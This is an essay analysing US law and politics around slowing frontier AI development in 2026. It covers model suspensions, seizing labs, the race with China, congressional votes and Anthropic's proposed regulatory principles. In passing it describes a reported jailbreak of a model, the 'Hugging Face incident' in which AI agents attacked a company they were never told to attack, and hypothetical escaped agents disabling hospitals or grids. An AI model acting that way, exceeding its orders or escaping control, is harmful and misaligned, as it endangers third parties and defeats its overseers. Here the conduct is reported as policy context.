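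Blacklisting is also a poor way to speed a company up. The government would lose access to the company's existing models and gain no new ones, and the company would have less revenue to spend on training. The threat of blacklisting might still frighten executives into resuming work, but if it didn't, carrying it out would make the slowdown worse.

Still, the appeals court's reasoning could affect a cautious developer. If a company delayed its next model for safety reasons and updated its current one to refuse more hacking requests, the Pentagon could object that the update broke a tool it relies on for cyber operations. After the September ruling, the company couldn't defend the change just by saying it was meant to protect the public, because the company's motive no longer matters under the 2018 law.

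Judge Lin's findings suggest that criticising officials also puts a company at risk. If officials punished Anthropic partly for its criticism, a company that delays quietly should be safer than one whose chief executive publishes essays saying that the president's policy is too weak. Amodei announced his November delay in such an essay.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The clearest case of the government slowing an AI company began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two recently launched models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. Anthropic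 later postponed its own training by six weeks or more, which is more than twice as long.

Anthropic described the letter as an export control directive that cited "national security authorities", but did not name the agency that sent it. The Commerce Department normally runs export controls on commercial technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, which explains how the government could use an export law to shut down a product there.

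The letter didn't explain the danger either. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said that the demonstration it saw had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*).

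This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and a model that can fix flaws in code can also help an attacker find them. But the government gave Anthropic only verbal details of the jailbreak. If the company described the problem accurately, the order was an overreaction. Anthropic warned that the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything, since no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

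The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) wrote in March that the threat to use the Defense Production Act was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation the US government had ever attempted. The June order has a better claim to that description, because the government carried it out, and did so within hours and without a hearing.

Anthropic complied, although it had fought the Pentagon in two courts. The company said it was dealing with a misunderstanding and hoped to restore access soon, so it had a reason to negotiate first. Suing would also have been harder, because Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies, which leaves companies mainly with constitutional claims. A president can therefore stop a release faster, and with weaker judicial checks, than he could force one.

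Export controls can slow research as well as sales. Frontier laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and an order like the one in June would bar those researchers from using a model to build its successor. That would slow recursive self-improvement, which worries Amodei most, but American employees could continue the work. To halt training across a whole company, the president would need a different power, such as the one in Amodei's proposed legislation.

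### Could a president seize a laboratory?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three on 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure.

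Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president can only act under a statute or the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. Truman's role as commander in chief didn't let him take over private businesses at home to keep them producing. But later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's authorisation. His power is then at its greatest, and he loses only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
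2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could take over private property, and Truman had not followed them.

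A president who seized Anthropic to end a training delay would be doing roughly what Truman did, taking over a company to keep it producing. To get into the first category, he would need a statute. The obvious one was Title II of the original Defense Production Act, which let presidents requisition property, but Congress allowed it to expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory orders, but those orders must be for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. A model sold to millions of people doesn't fit that description.

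The president's lawyers would therefore argue for the second category, because Congress has never decided who may take over an AI laboratory. The company would argue for the third, because Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property, let it lapse and kept only narrower powers. The company has the better argument, although a court might hesitate to infer much about AI from what Congress let lapse in 1953.

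The reason for the seizure would probably matter too. A president who took over a laboratory merely because it was training too slowly would be in much the same position as Truman and would probably lose. If thousands of escaped agents were disabling hospitals and only their developer's computers could stop them, judges would be much more reluctant to end the seizure. Jackson was realistic about this when he said that events were likely to decide cases in the second category.

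The Constitution would also require the government to pay a fair price for whatever it took. At the February valuation, buying all of Anthropic would cost more than twelve times the $30.4 billion the Pentagon requested for all Defense Production Act spending in the 2027 budget year. A temporary takeover would cost less, but the company could still seek compensation for its losses.

Winning in court might not undo the damage from a government takeover. When Truman lost, he returned the steel mills and they could operate as before. If officials held an AI laboratory for the same eight weeks, they could copy the model weights or pass technical secrets to a rival, and many of the researchers might leave. The company would need a judge to act within days, and would risk lasting harm if the first one refused.

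### Shares, contracts, chips and electricity

The government can gain influence over a company without seizing it. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, most of which the government had already promised Intel as grants. The deal made the government one of Intel's largest shareholders. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, but the executive kept his job after meeting with Trump.

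The government's Intel shares give it little control over the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't let the government order a training run, but it could change the government's incentives, because the government would lose money if the company fell behind.

A "golden share", which carries special vetoes, would give the government far more control over an AI developer's pace. The government acquired one in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary warned that the government would use its veto. Truman lost in the Supreme Court after seizing steel mills to keep them running, whereas the Trump administration was threatening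 to use a right that the company's owner had agreed to.

The government can't impose a golden share on a company that needs nothing from it. Nippon Steel accepted one because it needed permission for a foreign takeover. A frontier laboratory raising money from private investors can probably refuse one, at least until it wants a federal loan, a huge contract or approval for a deal. The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would set terms for equity investments made under it, so its sponsors evidently expect more such investments. Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, have promised to scrutinize the Pentagon's contracts and investments closely, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

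The government can also influence AI companies through their need for electricity and chips. In April 2026 Trump signed five determinations under Title III of the Defense Production Act, which deals with financial support. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* describes how they let the Energy Department offer loans and purchase commitments for power plants, fuel supplies and grid equipment. The determinations don't force developers to do anything, but data centres need power, so officials can make it easier or harder for a particular company to expand by choosing which projects to support. Officials have similar influence, through export licences, over American developers that want to run advanced chips abroad.

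Colin Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. His employer, the Cato Institute, opposes most such intervention, but the uses of the act in 2026 alone support his argument. Government help under the act mostly encourages faster AI development, since a government that has paid for power plants will want companies to use the electricity. The government could also attach safety conditions to its help, or withhold it from a company it thought reckless.

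### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up running the development of superintelligence. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He thought this could happen without outright nationalisation. The laboratories and cloud companies might work for the national security state much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with the most important researchers moving to a secure site.

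No such project existed by early December 2026. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since his dates haven't passed, but the government would have to change course quickly. He was right that officials would start treating frontier models as a national security matter within a few years. The June export controls and the classified hacking tests that Trump ordered that month fit his account well, and many people in 2024 would have found both far-fetched.

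The closest thing to his project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It gives scientists access to the Energy Department's data and supercomputers and works with private AI companies. It doesn't put the government in charge of the companies' most capable models, and the companies still compete with each other.

Aschenbrenner expected the laboratories and the security agencies to draw together as the technology became more dangerous. Instead, the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, one of the country's leading developers, from its supply chain. Trump then chose, in the White House Accord, to let the companies police themselves. A disaster could still change his mind, and Aschenbrenner would probably say he always expected a shock to come first. Even then, the president would need Congress to pass a law, or the companies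 to agree, before he could lawfully take control of their work.

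## Why a US government would oppose, tolerate or back a slowdown

The law leaves a president a lot of choice. He can sponsor an agreement between AI companies or let them face the lawsuits alone, and he can ignore a single company's delay or punish the company for it. His choice will depend mostly on how much harm he thinks a slowdown would do to the country, and the harm Trump and his advisers keep raising is losing to China.

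### The race with China

The race argument depends on two claims, that China is only months behind and that slowing down would let it get ahead. People often treat evidence for the first as proof of the second.

Most estimates put the American lead over China at four to ten months. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one index of capability. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. In November 2026 Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and said the United States had roughly seven times as much computing power as China.

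Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. On 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, the gap was about seven months, but AISI trusted that result less because it came from fewer scenarios, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

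The true US lead may be larger, because Chinese models do better on published test questions than on secret ones. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on published questions but eight to ten months behind on secret ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index instead describes the gap as "effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reported. The two kinds of estimate don't necessarily conflict, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

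Amodei said in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them. His "6 to 12 months" is a forecast for a dangerous swarm of agents, not an estimate of the American lead.

That rule leaves room for some slowing, which people who make the race argument usually ignore. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a well-known coding leaderboard, and David Sacks argued that the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. He had already called GLM-5.2 as good as the "currently available" American models, according to Hindustan Times' *Chips, theft and a shutdown*. That was around the end of June, when the Trump administration was itself keeping Anthropic's best model off the market.

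Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks the fear of losing that lead is partly psychological and is sustained by Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use it on. And of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

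She is right that no lead can ever be big enough if nobody has set a target size. She is also convincing on timing, because power stations and graduates would help China little during a slowdown of a few months. Officials still have some reason to worry, because AISI found that the gap in hacking skill was narrowing, and a president who misjudged China could not easily undo the mistake.

### How much of the lead a waiting period would use

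Amodei's proposed legal wait makes the question concrete. Suppose that a developer must wait 60 to 90 days before each new model may help build the next, that the wait delays the next model by its full length, and that Chinese labs carry on at their present speed. Starting from a lead of 6 to 12 months, the sum is simple:

| Generations in the year | Lead used | Left of a 6-month lead | Left of a 12-month lead |
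|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2–3 months | 3–4 months | 9–10 months |
| Two | 4–6 months | 0–2 months | 6–8 months |
| Three | 6–9 months | None, or up to 3 months behind | 3–6 months |

A 60-day wait for one generation a year would probably not use up even the shorter lead, but waits for two generations might. If the lead is only four months, the low end of the estimates, two 60-day waits would use it up.

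The bottom row overstates the loss in a single year. Three 90-day waits would take about nine months, leaving three months to build three models. A company that would otherwise finish a model every four months would need six or seven months per model with the wait, so it would lose four or five months of progress over twelve months. A six-month lead would last 14 to 18 months. The loss would continue every year until the rule ended or China slowed down too.

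Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models become dangerous. But by his own rule, the United States can't safely gain a year by slowing down without China if it is only six or nine months ahead. It would need a longer lead or Chinese cooperation, which is presumably why he asks for both.

The sum leaves out several things, most of which make the loss smaller. During the wait, a company could keep working with older models, preparing data and building data centres. It could also run safety tests that it would have had to do anyway. A 90-day wait might therefore delay the next model by much less than 90 days.

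Chinese labs also learn from American models, mainly by distillation, but they don't depend on it entirely. An American slowdown would therefore slow them to some extent, though the American lead could still shrink. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called the Chinese model Kimi K3 genuinely capable, and NDTV reported that some people see it as evidence that Chinese companies no longer simply copy.

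Export controls could slow Chinese labs further. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. The same page reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close to the frontier despite their chip shortage because of smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and distillation. Curbs on chip rental and distillation could widen the gap with the frontier to as much as nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

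On 30 November Amodei backed three bills that Congress was considering adding to the annual defence bill. They would track chips sold abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, The Business Times reported. If the bills held China back, they could make up for some of the lead the US would lose in a slowdown.

However, a month's lead matters more when AI improves faster. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average, a gap Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI starts improving itself quickly, a four-month lead could mean a far bigger difference in ability, and a president would be less willing to give it up.

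The race argument is therefore a good reason to oppose a long slowdown by the United States alone, but a weak reason to oppose a short one. It barely applies to Anthropic's six-week delay, even though OpenAI had also recently delayed work, because six weeks is much shorter than most estimates of the US lead.

### Growth and share prices

The United States will spend about $700 billion on data centres in 2026, according to a Townhall opinion piece by Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center, a pro-market lobby group. That is roughly 2% of the country's annual output. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Without AI, some of that money and electricity would have gone to other uses, so growth would not have fallen by the full 92%. Even so, few presidents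 would want to risk losing the growth that does depend on AI.

Share prices also depend on AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025, American markets lost about $1 trillion in value and Nvidia's shares briefly fell 17%, according to Hindustan Times. Investors sold because they doubted that the industry would need so many expensive chips, and a national limit on training could revive that doubt.

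However, if training were limited, companies could still use their data centres to serve customers with the models they already have, and Zuckerberg has argued that they should devote most of their computing power to this. This reply is stronger for a three-month delay than for a two-year one, because investors who value Anthropic in the hundreds of billions of dollars are paying largely for models that don't exist yet.

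Investors didn't seem to mind a short delay in November. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day Amodei announced that it would postpone training, two weeks after the company went public in the biggest initial share offering in history. The rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, because the shares had fallen the week before and investors were also expecting Anthropic to announce something about encryption.

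A president who cares mainly about growth could also see a company's delay as ordinary prudence. Sacks told the developers in September that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack (quoted in Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He was accusing them of presenting self-interest as altruism. But that liability is also a reason for the government to let them wait, since a company that avoids ruinous lawsuits is good for the economy.

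### Military and intelligence demand

The armed forces and intelligence agencies want strong models partly because AI can now carry out much of a cyberattack by itself. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations relayed a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Trump had told every federal agency in February to stop using the company's tools. If the report is right, at least one agency wanted them enough to work around his order.

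Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) urges the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch" by speeding up AI for attack and defence. It says suspected Chinese hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that would profit if the government took this advice, but the danger it describes is plausible, because human defenders will be too slow if an adversary's agents can break into a network in minutes.

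The best reply is that an army needs weapons it can control. In the Hugging Face incident, agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. A commander whose agents did that to a neutral country's hospitals would have a serious problem. Time spent making agents stay within their orders therefore improves them as weapons. Booz Allen also wants binding deadlines for critical infrastructure operators to prepare, and those will be easier to meet if attackers' tools improve more slowly.

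The security agencies may even gain from some delays. A review period longer than the 30 days in Trump's June order would give officials more time to study a new model, fix the weaknesses it finds in American systems and perhaps exploit those it finds in other countries'. An intelligence chief could sensibly support later releases while opposing the slower training that Amodei wants.

### Security incidents

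Cyberattacks were the US government's clearest reason to slow AI down in 2026. In June, within days of Fable 5's launch, officials acted against it over a reported jailbreak, despite Trump's statements about winning the AI race.

The threat looked more concrete by late October, when people began to speak of a "Black October" after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, including one in GitLab, which many programmers use to store and manage code. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, called it the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize" (Lambert 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert was cautious about attributing that case to AI, because thieves robbed such exchanges long before AI could help them. He also took reports of overworked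 emergency teams as a sign that defenders were coping.

Incidents like these aren't clear grounds for slowing American companies. If hackers use a Chinese model that anyone can download, a pause at OpenAI wouldn't stop them, and it may deprive defenders of better tools for finding flaws before the hackers do. The case for a slowdown is stronger when the danger comes from a developer's own agents, as it did at Hugging Face. A president who hears only that "AI hacked a company" could reasonably decide either to slow AI development or to speed it up.

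### Public opinion and the November election

Americans are uneasy about AI, but the available polls are weak evidence that they would support a slowdown. Ossowski cites a Pew survey in which 40% of Americans expected AI to hurt society, 67% did not trust the government to regulate it, and 60% did not trust the companies. Ossowski gives the percentages without the questions, and none of them concerns the speed of development. Someone who distrusts both the government and the companies might dislike a federal limit as much as a pact among companies.

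A Gallup survey in the spring of 2025 is more useful because its question included a trade-off. People chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. They chose the rules by 80% to 9%. But the question didn't mention competition with China, the drawback Trump talks about, and people answered it more than a year before the events of 2026. It also didn't cover whether rival companies should be allowed to agree on a slower pace.

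Public opinion on AI matters to a president only if it affects how people vote. Garekar wrote in September that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act because voters were souring on AI and data centres. After the June restrictions, some people speculated that an administration with low approval ratings was turning to AI regulation because voters feared for their jobs, but the security explanation fits the June order better.

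The Democrats' victory in November wasn't necessarily a vote for slowing AI, because voters had many other reasons to punish the president's party. Trump can't run again, so electoral pressure reaches him mainly through Republicans who can still run for office.

### The physicists who kept quiet about fission

Scientists have twice agreed to hold back a dangerous technology before the American government had decided what to do about it. The first case began early in 1939, just after physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. He asked colleagues in several countries not to publish measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, because the measurements would show whether a chain reaction was possible.

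Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to withhold its results and published them in March and April. The Americans then published theirs, and within days of the April paper German scientists had alerted their government. One group's refusal was enough to end the plan, and pessimists expect Meta to end a voluntary pact in roughly the same way.

The second attempt to keep uranium research secret worked. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send uranium papers to a committee, which asked authors to delay publishing anything sensitive. Physicists held back a paper predicting that uranium could be turned into another explosive element, now called plutonium. Enrico Fermi also withheld his finding that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists got a worse result for graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians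 disagree about how much that mistake mattered.

The government took over fission research gradually. President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939, with a first budget of $6,000. A federal defence research committee absorbed it in June 1940, and the army took charge in 1942. Officials welcomed the scientists' silence because it might slow Germany down without slowing American work. Once they understood the military value of fission, they sped up the research as much as they could.

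The case shows that rivals for scientific credit can restrain themselves if they share a fear and journals help check on them. It also suggests that a government that sees a technology as a weapon will support secrecy much more readily than delay. But the physicists gave up some credit for a few years, while an AI company that waits may lose customers, revenue and the money to train its next model.

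### The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

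The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued its own guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, once the work proved safer than feared.

This is a much better precedent for pacing, because the scientists actually stopped and the government then supported them. The scientists had made that easy by calling for a short, narrow pause and knowing what they wanted to do with the time. The NIH could also enforce its rules without a new law, by taking away a laboratory's grants. The government doesn't have this leverage over AI companies, which pay for their training runs with private money. Anthropic didn't change its mind even when it lost its Pentagon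 contract.

Money is again the biggest difference. When Berg wrote his letter, nobody was selling products made with recombinant DNA. Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded in 1976, the same year as the guidelines. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should agree on rules with the public early, because it will be too late once companies dominate the research. By that standard, the AI companies are asking too late.

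Soviet biologists came to Asilomar while their government was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would use the new methods. Few of the Americans knew they had a rival. The pause was too short for this to matter much, but the episode shows that a government can send scientists to a safety conference while preparing to cheat. A president would be right to remember that China could do the same.

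### What could change a president's position

A private warning from his own officials might persuade Trump to slow training. A warning about one jailbreak moved officials to act in June, whereas months of public letters and essays have not persuaded him. The intelligence agencies would be especially persuasive if they found a model that could break the encryption protecting government secrets. According to The Business Times, some people speculated in late November that new mathematical results from AI labs could weaken some encryption. If that is true, even people who want the strongest possible models might want nobody else to have them for a while.

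A major attack would also put pressure on him, and Garekar judged significant legislation unlikely without one. The cause would matter as much as the damage. If an American company's agents escaped and shut down a power grid, the president could hardly keep saying that companies can police themselves. If Chinese hackers did the same damage with a Chinese model, he would probably demand faster American development. The Hugging Face incident had the kind of cause that would support a slowdown, but it did too little harm to force one.

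The effect of a stock market crash on the government's position is harder to predict. If investors lost faith in AI, companies would cut their spending, so a slowdown would cost the economy less. But a president facing a recession might do everything possible to keep the data-centre boom going.

The president can prepare before a disaster happens. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, advises the government to work with China to develop guidelines and verification methods for automated AI research, so that it has the option of cooperating later. That would cost little and wouldn't require him to accept that a slowdown is necessary now.

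News from China could push him the other way. Tang Jie, who co-founded the company behind GLM-5.2, wants to match Fable 5 by the first quarter of 2027. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so a model that met that target would be seven to nine months behind, about the same gap as today. Headlines would probably say that China had caught up, and a president who believed them would have another reason to refuse a slowdown.

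## What Congress and the states could do without the president

A slowdown could become law without Trump's support. Congress can override his veto, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but a federal limit on the pace of AI would still need many Republican votes. State laws don't need his signature, and several states already regulate frontier AI. So far, though, the main state laws require companies to disclose information rather than delay development.

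### The votes in the new Congress

In November Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by the count of the podcast host Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The House figure is a minimum rather than a certified total. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill and nobody was absent, the bill would need this many Republicans:

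| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 40 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, because the issue divides the parties less than most and Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action. In the House, ten members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

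An override is much harder, because a quarter of Republican senators and more than a fifth of Republican representatives would have to vote against their own president. Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, after he vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020. But he had lost an election and had three weeks left in office, so Republicans had less to fear from him than they will in 2027. Wiblin, who wants much stricter AI rules, doubts that Congress could override a veto of a strong bill unless another incident shocks the public at least as much as the Hugging Face attack did.

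### Putting pressure on Trump without an override

Congress can attach AI provisions to bills that the president needs. The defence bill, which Wiblin counts among these, is less safe from a veto than he suggests. It authorises military spending but does not provide the money, and Trump vetoed it in 2020, partly because it did not change a law that shields social media companies from lawsuits. A bill that funds the government gives Congress more leverage, which Wiblin would use to get proper funding for CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models.

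Congress can also use spending bills to restrict what agencies do. In 2014 it began denying the Justice Department money to interfere with state medical cannabis laws. It could also deny the department money to challenge state AI laws or to sue companies over a safety agreement. Private plaintiffs could still sue under the second ban, so it would protect companies about as well as a promise from the department not to sue.

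Some limits on AI might attract enough Republican votes to override a veto if supporters presented them as measures against China. Wiblin suggests requiring companies to secure their model weights against Chinese theft before training more powerful models. Few members of Congress would want to defend leaving the weights exposed. Such a law could also work as a pause, since a company that failed the security test would have to stop training until it passed.

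Congressional committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. The Justice Department, which answers to Trump, decides whether to prosecute a witness for contempt, but either chamber can ask a court to enforce a subpoena against a company. Wiblin wants companies to say under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests. The answers would help Congress write a law but would not stop a training run. If an executive testified that rivals had discussed timing, that could also help the subscribers who are suing over the alleged slowdown agreement.

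The Senate could also refuse to confirm a head of the Antitrust Division until the nominee explained how he would treat a pacing agreement. This is weak leverage over a president willing to leave the division under an acting head, as Trump did in 2026.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei set out what he thinks a frontier AI law should contain. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, and the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) give the terms of his five principles:

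1. Risk assessment. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model before they start training it or using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release and also its training or use inside the company.
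3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them. They could work for the government or for licensed private organisations.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. Pacing by capability. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures a model needs at each one. It could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold without those measures, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

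The power over training is the main addition to what Amodei wanted in June. He asked then for mandatory testing that went beyond Trump's order, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His framework would have let an agency block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration grounds unsafe aircraft, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the November version close to a licence to train and thinks it is the essay's most far-reaching idea.

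Amodei names CAISI as a suitable agency for the fifth principle. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, so its officials ultimately answer to Trump. Even if Congress overrode his veto, his appointees could set the thresholds so high that no model reached them. Congress could prevent this by writing the first thresholds into the law.

A reluctant agency would find the waiting period harder to undermine because it would apply without any finding of danger. Officials would only have to decide whether a model was "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment work, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). These exceptions could become a loophole, since research that makes a model follow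 instructions more reliably often makes it more useful too.

Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Anthropic had reason to ask for this after the letter that shut down Fable 5 in June. Amodei doesn't specify a right to appeal in court, but unless Congress said otherwise, a company could challenge a block under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets judges set aside arbitrary agency decisions. That would give companies more recourse than they had in June, when the government used a law that excludes most such challenges. The model would normally stay blocked during the case, though a judge could suspend the order.

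A law like this would replace a coordinated slowdown rather than legalize one, because the companies would obey the same rule without agreeing on anything among themselves. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected landlords' claim that a city's rent ceiling was a form of price fixing, because the city had imposed the ceiling on its own. By the same reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic could both wait 90 days if the law required it, but they would still need an antitrust exemption to agree on a longer wait, such as 120 days.

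### Would the speed limit be slow enough?

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short and would still let AI progress speed up dramatically, Common Dreams reported. The numbers support him. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If AI help cut the time needed for a new generation from 12 months to six, a 90-day wait would bring it back up to about nine months, still faster than before. The agency would have to double the wait to cancel out the gain.

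Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. This is a serious problem for the second and fifth principles, which depend on tests, but less so for the waiting period, which would give people time to study a model even if nobody knew beforehand what to test for.

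Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power because thresholds reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that thresholds also don't directly reduce demand for chips, which could make them easier to pass. But a cap would be much easier to check and wouldn't require anyone to measure how dangerous a model is.

As of early December, the principles were an outline with no bill or sponsor. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new Congress, according to Parekh, but have not committed to Amodei's terms. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Opponents on the right suspect that Amodei wants to slow down his competitors, and others object to giving officials such power over companies.

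Hot Air relays a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation would cover any model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about 1% of what today's leading models use. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. However, the framework Anthropic published in June also required a company to have more than $500 million in AI revenue or to spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If the sample bill kept that requirement, it would be unlikely to affect small companies.

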